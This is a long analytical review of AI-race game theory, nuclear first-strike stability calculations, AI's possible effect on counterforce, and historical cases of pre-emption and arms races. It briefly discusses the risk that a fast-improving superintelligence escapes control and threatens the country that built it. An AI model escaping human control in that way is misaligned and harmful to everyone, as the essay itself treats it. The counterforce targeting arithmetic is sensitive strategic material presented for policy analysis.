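Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND derive a general condition for a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Each can develop at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*.

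A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than *c*, and mutual restraint is stable if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so a cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 gives an assurance game. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases because once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost, and the other can't avoid it by holding back.

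*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to wait or deploy, because it enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out. But a loss cancels out only if it is the same whichever option a player takes. In the RAND model, this is true against a rival that is already accelerating, but not against one that is holding back, because the player's own acceleration then creates the loss. In the example of the two developers, one that cuts its tests while its rival remains careful raises the overall risk of disaster from 5 to 15.5 percent.

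Restraint is also harder to maintain when both countries think AGI is near. In one version of the RAND model, AGI arrives by chance in some round, and until then each country earns returns from ordinary AI. If the gain is 1.6 and the cost is 1, restraint is stable only if it earns more than acceleration in those earlier rounds. The difference must be at least 0.07 per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 0.6 if the chance is 50 percent.

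*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The firms race when this risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, with the leader stopping at some point to wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

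Two firms level with the safety limit earn more by pacing together than by racing together if the effective risk of disaster is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both advance at top speed. If profits would grow by 4 percent a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, a constant risk of 2 percent a year is enough to favor pacing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms ignore harm to everyone else. Firms that took this harm into account would find pacing easier to sustain.

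Fudenberg and Koh conclude from this model that transparency about internal capabilities helps to sustain pacing. A firm that breaks away gains little if its rival sees this and speeds up at once, but if it can hide its progress until release, it can build a lead before the rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model have no later moves in which to respond to cheating.

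### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to proposals that the United States race China to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make the race self-defeating.

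If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States finished building it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The American project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and leave no spare time for safety.

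The same assumptions imply a greater risk of losing control of the system. A system would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain a decisive advantage over every other military and AI. That would leave little time to develop methods of control, and an uncontrolled system with that much power would threaten the country that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of the project would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would endanger the democracy that supporters of the race want to defend.

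Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. For the developers in the earlier example, the threshold was 78 percent, so cooperation can be hard even in an assurance game. The threshold is low here because Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint five times as highly as racing alone.

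They also describe a state that would race. It believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. It would not build if an agreement could reduce the chance of China building to below 10 percent, or if racing added more than 10 percentage points of risk from war and abuse of power at home. The dispute is then over the size of these risks, and neither side has good estimates of them.

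The danger of war is the most doubtful part of the argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think a government might take the risk if it could see the other side's AI improving itself at explosive speed. If leaders are this ill-informed, preventive war is less likely, but they also have less reason to race.

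### Whether a lead buys time, and whether losing is worse

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should try to stay well ahead in AI because it could use part of its lead to work on safety. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports his argument, since a team with a large enough lead takes every precaution when all capabilities are public. But the model assigns leads at random, while a country has to race to gain one, and its rival can respond.

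A country with a 12-month lead could spend six months on safety and still finish first. But if its racing provoked the rival to speed up and cut the lead to three months, the country would have less time for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Theft could also shrink the lead, since a rival that copied a finished model would catch up with little effort.

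Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires more than a lead. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government without causing unacceptable harm. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration does.

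Supporters of racing can reply that restraint would be worse, because the rival might win. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty unstable, since a country that broke it could gain a permanent lead within months. The commentator Hunter Ash, who does not share the worries of AI safety advocates, argues that even on their view deterrence cannot work as it does with nuclear weapons. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but safety advocates regard building AGI and using it as the same act. A country that held back while its rival secretly succeeded would be left with no way to retaliate. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

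The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both men and disputes Ash's figure. If winning is worth *W* and disaster costs *D*, a country whose rival is holding back should hold back too when the chance of disaster is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, but 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad. One commenter objects that some people might value winning as highly as they fear disaster, for example if they expected superintelligence to let them live almost forever. Their threshold would be close to Ash's.

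The formula does not include how bad losing would be, because a country cannot lose to a rival that really is holding back. But the worse losing would be, the surer a country must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back itself. Suppose that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that a system built by either side has a 20 percent chance of causing one. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is four times as bad, it needs to be at least 67 percent sure. Ash raises the possibility of a secret programme, which is a reason to demand better verification but does not turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

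## Calculations of a disarming nuclear strike

A country's losses after striking first depend mostly on how many enemy weapons survive its attack. The examples in the earlier models assumed losses of 20 or 100 cities. Analysts estimate these losses with a force-exchange calculation, which works through an imagined nuclear war step by step.

### From warheads to survivors

The analyst lists the weapons the attacker wants to destroy, assumes how many warheads the attacker will aim at each, and estimates the chance that one warhead destroys its target. These figures give the number of weapons likely to survive. The analyst then assumes the victim fires the surviving weapons in retaliation, subtracts those that missile defences may stop, and estimates the damage the rest would do to the attacker.

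If one warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a missile silo, the silo has a 20 percent chance of surviving. A second warhead cuts that to 4 percent if the two fail independently. In general, *n* warheads that each succeed with probability *p* destroy a target with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos. If every missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can fire 20 missiles, put two warheads on each enemy silo and expect to destroy 96. If every missile carries one warhead, the same attack would take 200 missiles, and the attacker has only 100.

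| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Enemy missiles destroyed | Warheads the attacker has left | Warheads the victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (one warhead per silo) | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 (two per silo) | 96 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 67 (two per silo) | 96 | 99 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 (two per silo) | 96 | 800 | 40 |

When two sides begin with equal forces and each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force and ends the exchange weaker than its victim. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker ends with 20 times as many warheads as the victim.

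A missile with many warheads is also a more tempting target. In 1983 an American commission headed by Brent Scowcroft argued for putting MX missiles, with ten warheads each, in silos. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general and defence analyst, writes in a 2008 memoir published by RAND that this reduced stability by concentrating so much of the American force in a few vulnerable places. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, also carried ten warheads, so ten SS-18s could aim two warheads at each of 50 MX silos. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the attack could have destroyed about 48 missiles carrying 480 warheads.

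In the example, firing two warheads at each silo leaves an average of four silos intact, which does not disarm the enemy. The chance of destroying every silo is under 2 percent. Four warheads per silo would raise it to 85 percent.

Failures may not be independent either. Suppose that a missile works 89 percent of the time and that each warhead it delivers destroys its silo 90 percent of the time, so the overall chance is again 80 percent. Two warheads from different missiles still destroy 96 percent of silos, but two from the same missile destroy only 88 percent, because both are lost if the missile fails. An attacker can avoid this by aiming warheads from different missiles at each silo, but that does not help with a mistake that affects every warhead. If the silos are stronger than the attacker thinks and the true overall chance is 60 percent, 16 missiles survive instead of four.

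### How much to spend on the enemy's weapons

An attacker must also decide how many warheads to use on the enemy's weapons and how many to keep for other targets. Canavan calculates this split for two equal sides in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (2001). Each side has 500 vulnerable missiles, plus 250 missiles that would survive any attack and carry two warheads each. One warhead again has an 80 percent chance of destroying a vulnerable missile.

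When the vulnerable missiles carry one warhead each, the attacker does best to aim about 0.6 warheads at each of them on average. The attacker then has about 700 warheads left for airfields, ports and similar targets, and the victim has about 760 for retaliation. When the vulnerable missiles carry three warheads each, the attacker aims about 1.7 at each and has about 1,150 left for other targets, while the victim has about 600 for retaliation.

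The victim's 250 survivable missiles supply 500 of the retaliating warheads in both cases, so adding warheads to the other missiles does little to protect the attacker. It does make the attacker's first strike much heavier, which increases the losses of the side struck first. In Canavan's model, the incentive to strike comes about equally from the smaller losses of going first and the larger losses of going second.

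### The RAND index

American analysts usually judged nuclear forces by asking whether Soviet leaders would lose more by attacking than by keeping the peace. Kent thought this question was incomplete, because leaders in a crisis might compare attacking with being attacked. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) therefore compared how badly each superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike.

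The calculations began with what Kent called drawdown curves, which show how many weapons each side has left as an attack proceeds. The attacker first hits the targets where each warhead destroys the most weapons, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, then silos, and finally the areas of ocean where submarines patrol. At some point, another warhead fired at the other side's weapons prevents so little damage to the attacker that it would do better to keep the warhead.

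The next step was to turn surviving weapons into damage. By the RAND estimates, 2,000 warheads could destroy 80 percent of what the United States valued but only about 55 percent of what the Soviet Union valued, because American people and industry were more concentrated. Kent then defined a side's cost as

*C* = *D*own + 0.3 × (1 − *D*enemy),

where *D* is the share of each side's assets that the war destroys. The second term counts an enemy's escape from damage as a loss, but a smaller one than damage at home. Kent chose the weight of 0.3 himself.

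The index divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second and multiplies the two ratios. The result is 1 if neither side gains by striking first and 0 if either could strike first at no cost. The table uses invented figures for two equal sides.

| | Vulnerable forces | Protected forces |
|---|---|---|
| Damage the first striker suffers / inflicts | 50% / 90% | 85% / 90% |
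| Cost of striking first | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Cost of striking second | 1.05 | 0.945 |
| Index | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Kent and colleagues concluded in 1988 that the forces of the time were not unduly unstable. According to Kent's memoir, neither side could limit its own losses much by striking first, because enough of the other side's weapons would survive even an attack on an ordinary day.

They also found that cutting numbers alone does little for stability and may reduce it, because the types of weapons and how each side deploys them matter more than the total. If a country with 20 submarines, each carrying 100 warheads, scraps ten and still keeps half its fleet at sea, its secure retaliation falls from 1,000 warheads to 500. Banning mobile land missiles would also remove weapons that are hard to hit. Kent recalls that his team found, but decided not to emphasise, that some cheating on treaties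 could be stabilising. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were, neither could destroy them.

Contrary to a common belief about crises, Kent's team advised leaders to see early alerts as stabilising, since submarines at sea and bombers ready for take-off are harder to destroy. The index supports this advice only as far as the weapons go. It leaves out stress, bad information and misread intentions, which Kent regarded as important but impossible to quantify. In Schelling's model of warning systems, a rival's alert can make a government more likely to act on a false alarm, so an alert that raised the index could still make war more likely. Davis (1989) approached the problem through models of how people decide, in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*.

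The index also omits each side's chance of striking first, which Canavan added to the calculation. When the vulnerable missiles in his example carry five warheads each, a side's loss is 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.74 if it strikes second and 0.38 if neither side strikes. Peace carries a loss because his formula, like Kent's, counts an undamaged enemy as a loss. A side certain of striking first would prefer war, but one that thought itself equally likely to be struck first would expect a loss of about 0.54 from war and keep the peace. It would have to be more than 88 percent sure of striking first to prefer war. These results depend heavily on how much a government wants to hurt its enemy, which Canavan concedes outsiders cannot directly observe.

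### Why a weak missile defence can help an attacker

In 1983 President Reagan proposed building defences that would make nuclear missiles useless. Supporters argued that such defences would also make the relationship between the superpowers more stable. Kent and DeValk tested this claim with hypothetical forces. They gave the Soviet Union 7,000 warheads, most of them on land, and the United States 5,000, most of them on submarines they assumed were invulnerable. Each side's defence could stop 3,800 warheads.

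| | If the United States strikes first | If the Soviet Union strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads aimed at silos | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Warheads that get past the defence | 0 | 1,200 |
| Victim's silo-based warheads that survive | 6,000 of 6,000 | 800 of 2,000 |
| Victim's submarine warheads | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Retaliating warheads that get through | 3,200 | 0 |

The Soviet strike sends five warheads at each American silo, and about a quarter of them get past the defence. Each of those has a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo, so about 40 percent of the silos survive. The United States can then retaliate with 3,800 warheads, exactly as many as the Soviet defence can stop.

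The same Soviet defence would fail against a full American attack, because 1,200 of the 5,000 warheads would get through. It would work only after a Soviet first strike had destroyed part of the American force. Kent called this "conditional survival", and a government in that position would have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis.

A real government could hardly rely on such a result. If the Soviet defence stopped 10 percent fewer warheads than expected, 380 would land. But American leaders would have to wonder whether Soviet leaders believed the calculation, and could respond by preparing to fire sooner.

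Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the index to missile defence. They concluded that a nationwide defence on either side would generally erode stability. A small defence might protect against accidental launches or attacks by other countries without eroding stability, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large to qualify. Both sides would also need effective bombers during any move to a world dominated by defences. They thought only two arrangements could prevent both first strikes and arms races: either both sides are defenceless against retaliation, or both can stop a full attack. Moving from one arrangement to the other would be dangerous. The superpowers had limited missile defences by treaty in 1972.

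### Accuracy and the claim of American primacy

After the Cold War, Russia's forces shrank while American weapons improved. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple exchange model to argue that mutual assured destruction (MAD) was ending. They wrote that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, meaning that it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. According to an account of the model that Mother Jones (2006) quoted before publication, the simulated attack destroyed the whole Russian arsenal even though the model assumed that American weapons were much less accurate and reliable than analysts expected.

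That caution concerned the American weapons. Lieber and Press had also pointed out that Russia had 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last years. The Russian specialist Pavel Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, replied that they relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that Russian commentators found the argument flawed in logic and method, and irresponsible because of its effect on US-Russian relations.

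*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) made a broader case that did not depend on Russia's decline. Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them. The article argued that better technology was weakening the first two methods and that arms cuts were weakening the third. Lieber and Press's International Security policy brief on the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance when the brief was written.

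An attack on 200 silos with two warheads aimed at each would have destroyed about 34 silos in 1985 and would destroy 198 now. An attacker would have needed 49 of the 1985 warheads per silo, or 9,800 in all, to match the current result. Greater accuracy also allows smaller explosions, which would kill fewer people nearby and might make leaders more willing to consider an attack. If these estimates are right, a country that relies on silos alone can no longer be sure of retaliating unless it launches its missiles before the attacker's warheads land.

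Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce and avoid further cuts to its arsenal. They argue that a treaty covering only nuclear weapons leaves fewer targets for conventional missiles, anti-submarine forces and cyber operations, which continue to improve. This agrees with Kent's finding that cuts can reduce stability, but it does not show that better counterforce would increase it. The RAND index implies that counterforce on either side lowers stability. Lieber and Press acknowledge that counterforce may provoke arms races, but consider them nearly inevitable anyway. Carr and MacDonald, researchers at MIT, replied that this claim would need much stronger evidence.

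Milne's *Hope Springs Eternal* (2017) supports the prediction that states will keep trying to escape the nuclear balance, but not that they will succeed. Her archival study finds that both superpowers could have relied on a durable balance from the early or middle 1960s, but neither was ever convinced that it would last. Each kept building weapons or changing its plans in the hope of escaping it. Her calculations of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China show that each could still devastate the other, although the United States might be able to reduce its losses under some conditions.

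### Mobile missiles and submarines

The evidence is weaker for hidden weapons than for silos. An attacker has to know where a mobile launcher will be when the warhead arrives, and the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since the attacker last saw it. A truck that drives at 50 kilometres an hour for half an hour could be anywhere within about 2,000 square kilometres. If the attacker saw it five minutes before impact, that area shrinks to about 55 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area.

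During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones and faster processing have since made mobile missiles easier to find. They also point out that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine.

This history bears on the RAND results, in which submarines at sea were among the weapons most likely to survive. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* adds that a secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. If American forces could really have destroyed the silos and the submarines at once, Soviet retaliation was less secure in those years than the index implied. But trailing submarines in peacetime is easier than sinking all of them within minutes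 of an attack on every silo, and no one could have rehearsed such an operation against the real targets.

### Whether AI could find them

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost. An attacker would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos before the other side could fire, and stop whatever survived. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment about tenfold by automating much of the engineering. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford programs for several of these tasks at once.

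Pimpale imagines large constellations of satellites searching for submarines. Radar can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers of certain frequencies can detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Since both would give only occasional sightings, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine. The same radar satellites could look for mobile launchers. He thinks the easiest time to attack would be a calm day, when Russia and China keep their launchers in known garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea.

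Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had already given reasons for doubt in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025. Seawater blocks almost all radar and light, so navies rely on sound to find submarines, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out signals that people miss, but he expects finding submarines to remain a matter of probability.

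An attacker that must destroy every submarine could fail even if it is very likely to destroy each one. If eight submarines are at sea and it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one survives. At 99 percent, the chance is still 8 percent, and Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The owners of the hidden weapons would also respond. They could jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, hang netting over roads or build dummy launchers. An attacker that could not tell 100 real launchers from 400 dummies would need 1,000 warheads instead of 200 to aim two at each. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Lalwani adds that a president told of a perfect AI targeting system would have no way to test it without starting the war.

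Pimpale replies in effect that a country with better AI could also defeat such tricks faster than its rival could invent them. He estimates that the leader could build the whole system within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead. Nobody can test that estimate yet, and he acknowledges that physical experiments would limit how much AI could speed up the work. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. A decade would then bring a century's worth of advances, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. They offer this as an illustration and decline to predict when or whether it will happen.

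The danger may be greatest during any short period when one side's sensing has improved and the other has not yet adapted. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or drones, but it might not notice software that found more in pictures the other side already had. Winter-Levy therefore thinks that better analysis of existing intelligence could start such a period without warning. The country with the advantage might hesitate to use it, but its rival could not count on that.

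### Golden Dome and the price of an interceptor

A country that could stop a few surviving missiles would not need a perfect first strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If one were fired at each warhead, they would stop about 24 warheads, far fewer than one submarine can carry.

Pimpale's scenario includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He writes that the United States is already pursuing a space-based defence through its Golden Dome programme, and compares the idea with Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the government abandoned because of its cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so an opponent can cheaply overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender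 could counter each dollar its opponent spent on missiles by spending ten cents on interceptors.

Kent's calculation suggests that this change would make both sides less safe if the country with the shield also has strong counterforce, although on the cost ratio alone it would favour defence and should make them safer. If an American strike could destroy 90 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal, a shield that could stop 60 warheads would be enough to block the retaliation, although it could not stop all 600. Even if the United States meant Golden Dome only for protection, Russian and Chinese planners would have to consider how it would perform after an American attack.

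Countries that fear for their nuclear deterrent could act before the leader in AI is able to disarm them. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. He also thinks they might sabotage the leader's AI projects or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres.

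## Historical cases of fear of being attacked or overtaken

Governments have often struck first or rushed to build weapons because they feared a rival was about to attack or overtake them. Historians can sometimes compare that fear with what the rival was actually doing.

### 1914: mobilisation and the belief in attack

In 1914 most soldiers in Europe's large armies were reservists with civilian jobs. To mobilise, a government called them up, armed them and sent them to the frontier by rail, following timetables that staff officers had prepared years in advance. An army could multiply its strength this way in about two weeks, so a country that began late would face a larger enemy for several days.

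After a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary decided, with German support, to attack Serbia. Russia backed Serbia. It began preliminary military measures on 25 July, ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary on 29 July and a general one on 30 July. Germany's plan for a war with Russia was to defeat France first by marching through Belgium. Germany could not mobilise and then wait, because the plan required it to capture the railway junction at Liège before the Belgians could prepare to defend it.

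In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) examines how much delay the leaders of 1914 thought they could risk. The French commander Joseph Joffre told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, warned Austria that every hour of delay made matters worse.

Some leaders also thought a country could mobilise in secret. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that Germany could do so and apparently believed, wrongly, that Russia could too. On the morning of Russia's general mobilisation, the German ambassador arrived at the foreign ministry with one of the red posters announcing it. Germany had needed up to two days to confirm Russia's preliminary measures, but it confirmed the general mobilisation and responded in under a day. Van Evera estimates that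 moving first could gain a state at most two to four days. By Joffre's reckoning, that was worth 20 to 48 miles.

A few days' lead is decisive only if an attacker can use it to conquer something. Many officers before the First World War thought conquest would be easy, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. Ferdinand Foch, later the supreme Allied commander, argued that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the margin grows to 10,000. His calculation assumes that every bullet is equally likely to hit, but defenders in trenches are harder to hit than attackers crossing open ground.

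In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), the political scientist Jack Snyder traced such beliefs partly to the armies' own interests. An offensive plan gave a general staff prestige and independence from civilians. French officers also liked a doctrine that favoured a professional army over reservists. Scott Sagan replied in 1986 that the powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies. France, for example, could help Russia only by attacking Germany. If Sagan is right, the powers would not have adopted defensive plans just because they understood machine guns better.

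The evidence that fear of an enemy moving first caused the First World War is mixed. Russia, France and Germany tried to hide several of their most important steps, which suggests they valued a head start. But Russia announced its partial mobilisation openly, and France delayed full mobilisation until Germany had issued ultimatums. The Prussian war minister thought Germany could start mobilising two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner. Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure". He also finds that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. If so, Russia's rigid timetable, which had no provision for mobilising against Austria alone, mattered less than many accounts suggest.

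### 1914: the case for a preventive war

There is stronger evidence that German leaders feared being overtaken. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent by 1917 and was building railways towards the German border. Moltke said in May 1914 that waiting would reduce Germany's chances. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". Germany had helped create the danger, because its own army expansion after 1912 had provoked larger ones in Russia and France.

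In 1961 the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had caused the First World War in a bid for world power. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, also rejects the idea that German leaders attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. He argues that they provoked the war to dominate Europe and knew that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He therefore disputes both the pre-emptive motive and the expectation of an easy victory in Van Evera's account.

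In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), three scholars disagree about Germany's role in starting the First World War. Marc Trachtenberg finds that Russian and French leaders also thought in preventive terms, so a preventive motive does not make Germany mainly responsible. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited success against Serbia, while Russia and France mobilised because they expected war within days. Stephen Schuker points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis, who introduced the forum, thinks the German leaders' fears were not unreasonable, even if they could have found a better way to deal with them.

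Moltke's wish for war "the sooner the better" fits a fear of Russia, an ambition to rule Europe, or both. Historians therefore agree more about his wish for war than about his motive. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the stronger side attacks to avoid worse terms later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Schuker's objection therefore weakens the claim that Germany acted in self-defence more than the claim that the war was preventive.

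### 1967: aircraft on open airfields

In May 1967, after receiving a false Soviet report that Israel was massing troops against Syria, Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves but could not keep them in uniform for long. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, explains that Israel needed its reservists to match Arab numbers, but their absence from civilian jobs threatened the economy with collapse. Israel was also so narrow that an Arab offensive could have cut it apart.

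Before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, both sides kept most of their combat aircraft on open airfields. An aircraft on the ground cannot defend itself, and a few bombs on the runway can trap the rest of its squadron. On the morning of 5 June, Israel sent nearly all of its roughly 200 combat aircraft to attack, keeping only about a dozen at home. They arrived after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed. Within hours they had destroyed nearly 300 of Egypt's roughly 420 combat aircraft, most of them on the ground. Israeli troops then advanced with little threat of air attack and won the war in six days.

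This was about as large a first-strike advantage as any in modern war, but Egypt's leaders underestimated it. According to several Egyptian accounts, President Nasser warned his commanders on 2 June that Israel would soon attack. He chose to let Israel strike first because an Egyptian first strike might have brought in the United States. The air force chief objected but expected to lose only about a fifth of his aircraft.

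Betts considers Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 the one clearly justified case of pre-emption, because the evidence that the Arab states were preparing to attack was as good as such evidence ever gets. Others doubt that Nasser meant to attack. American intelligence expected Israel to win even if Egypt struck first, and President Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister so. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff during the war, said in 1968 that the forces Nasser first sent into Sinai were too small for an offensive. In 1982 Prime Minister Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before the war, said that the Egyptian deployments did not prove that Nasser was about to attack.

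The two positions are compatible. Israel may have had good reason to fear an attack that Nasser had not ordered, and waiting was costly in any case. The open airfields increased the danger, but protecting them was cheap. Egypt built concrete aircraft shelters after the war, and Israel destroyed few Egyptian aircraft on the ground in the 1973 war.

### The atomic bomb project after the German threat

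In 1939 refugee physicists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Scientists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission the previous year, and nobody in Britain or the United States knew how far German work had advanced. The United States responded with the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed over 100,000 people at its peak. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes the project as a pre-emptive race against a supposed German effort. In this report's terms it was a race to build, because American and British officials feared that Germany would have the weapon first.

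The Allies were racing to build an atomic bomb before Germany, but the German authorities had decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build one. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed the German project was still at the laboratory stage. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the American project only to deter Germany, left soon afterwards, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the first bomb in July.

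Historians give several reasons why the work went on. The war with Japan continued, and officials had long assumed they would use the bomb once they had it. Roosevelt's military advisers had discussed a Japanese fleet as a target as early as May 1943. Many of the scientists were absorbed in the problem and wanted to know whether the bomb would work. If the project had stopped, General Leslie Groves, who ran it, would have had to explain $2 billion of secret spending that had produced no weapon. Some historians add that officials expected the bomb to give the United States more leverage over the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled Groves saying in 1944 that this was the bomb's main purpose, though he published the story four decades later.

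The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, but it continued after learning that Germany had none. By then the project had other purposes and powerful supporters. A government that starts a race out of fear may therefore carry on after the fear has gone, in which case better intelligence about the rival will slow it less than a simple model of a race implies.

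### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had little evidence of what those factories were making, so they estimated what the Soviet Union could build if it tried.

| American intelligence estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
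|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in 1961, from later evidence | About 4 to 6 |

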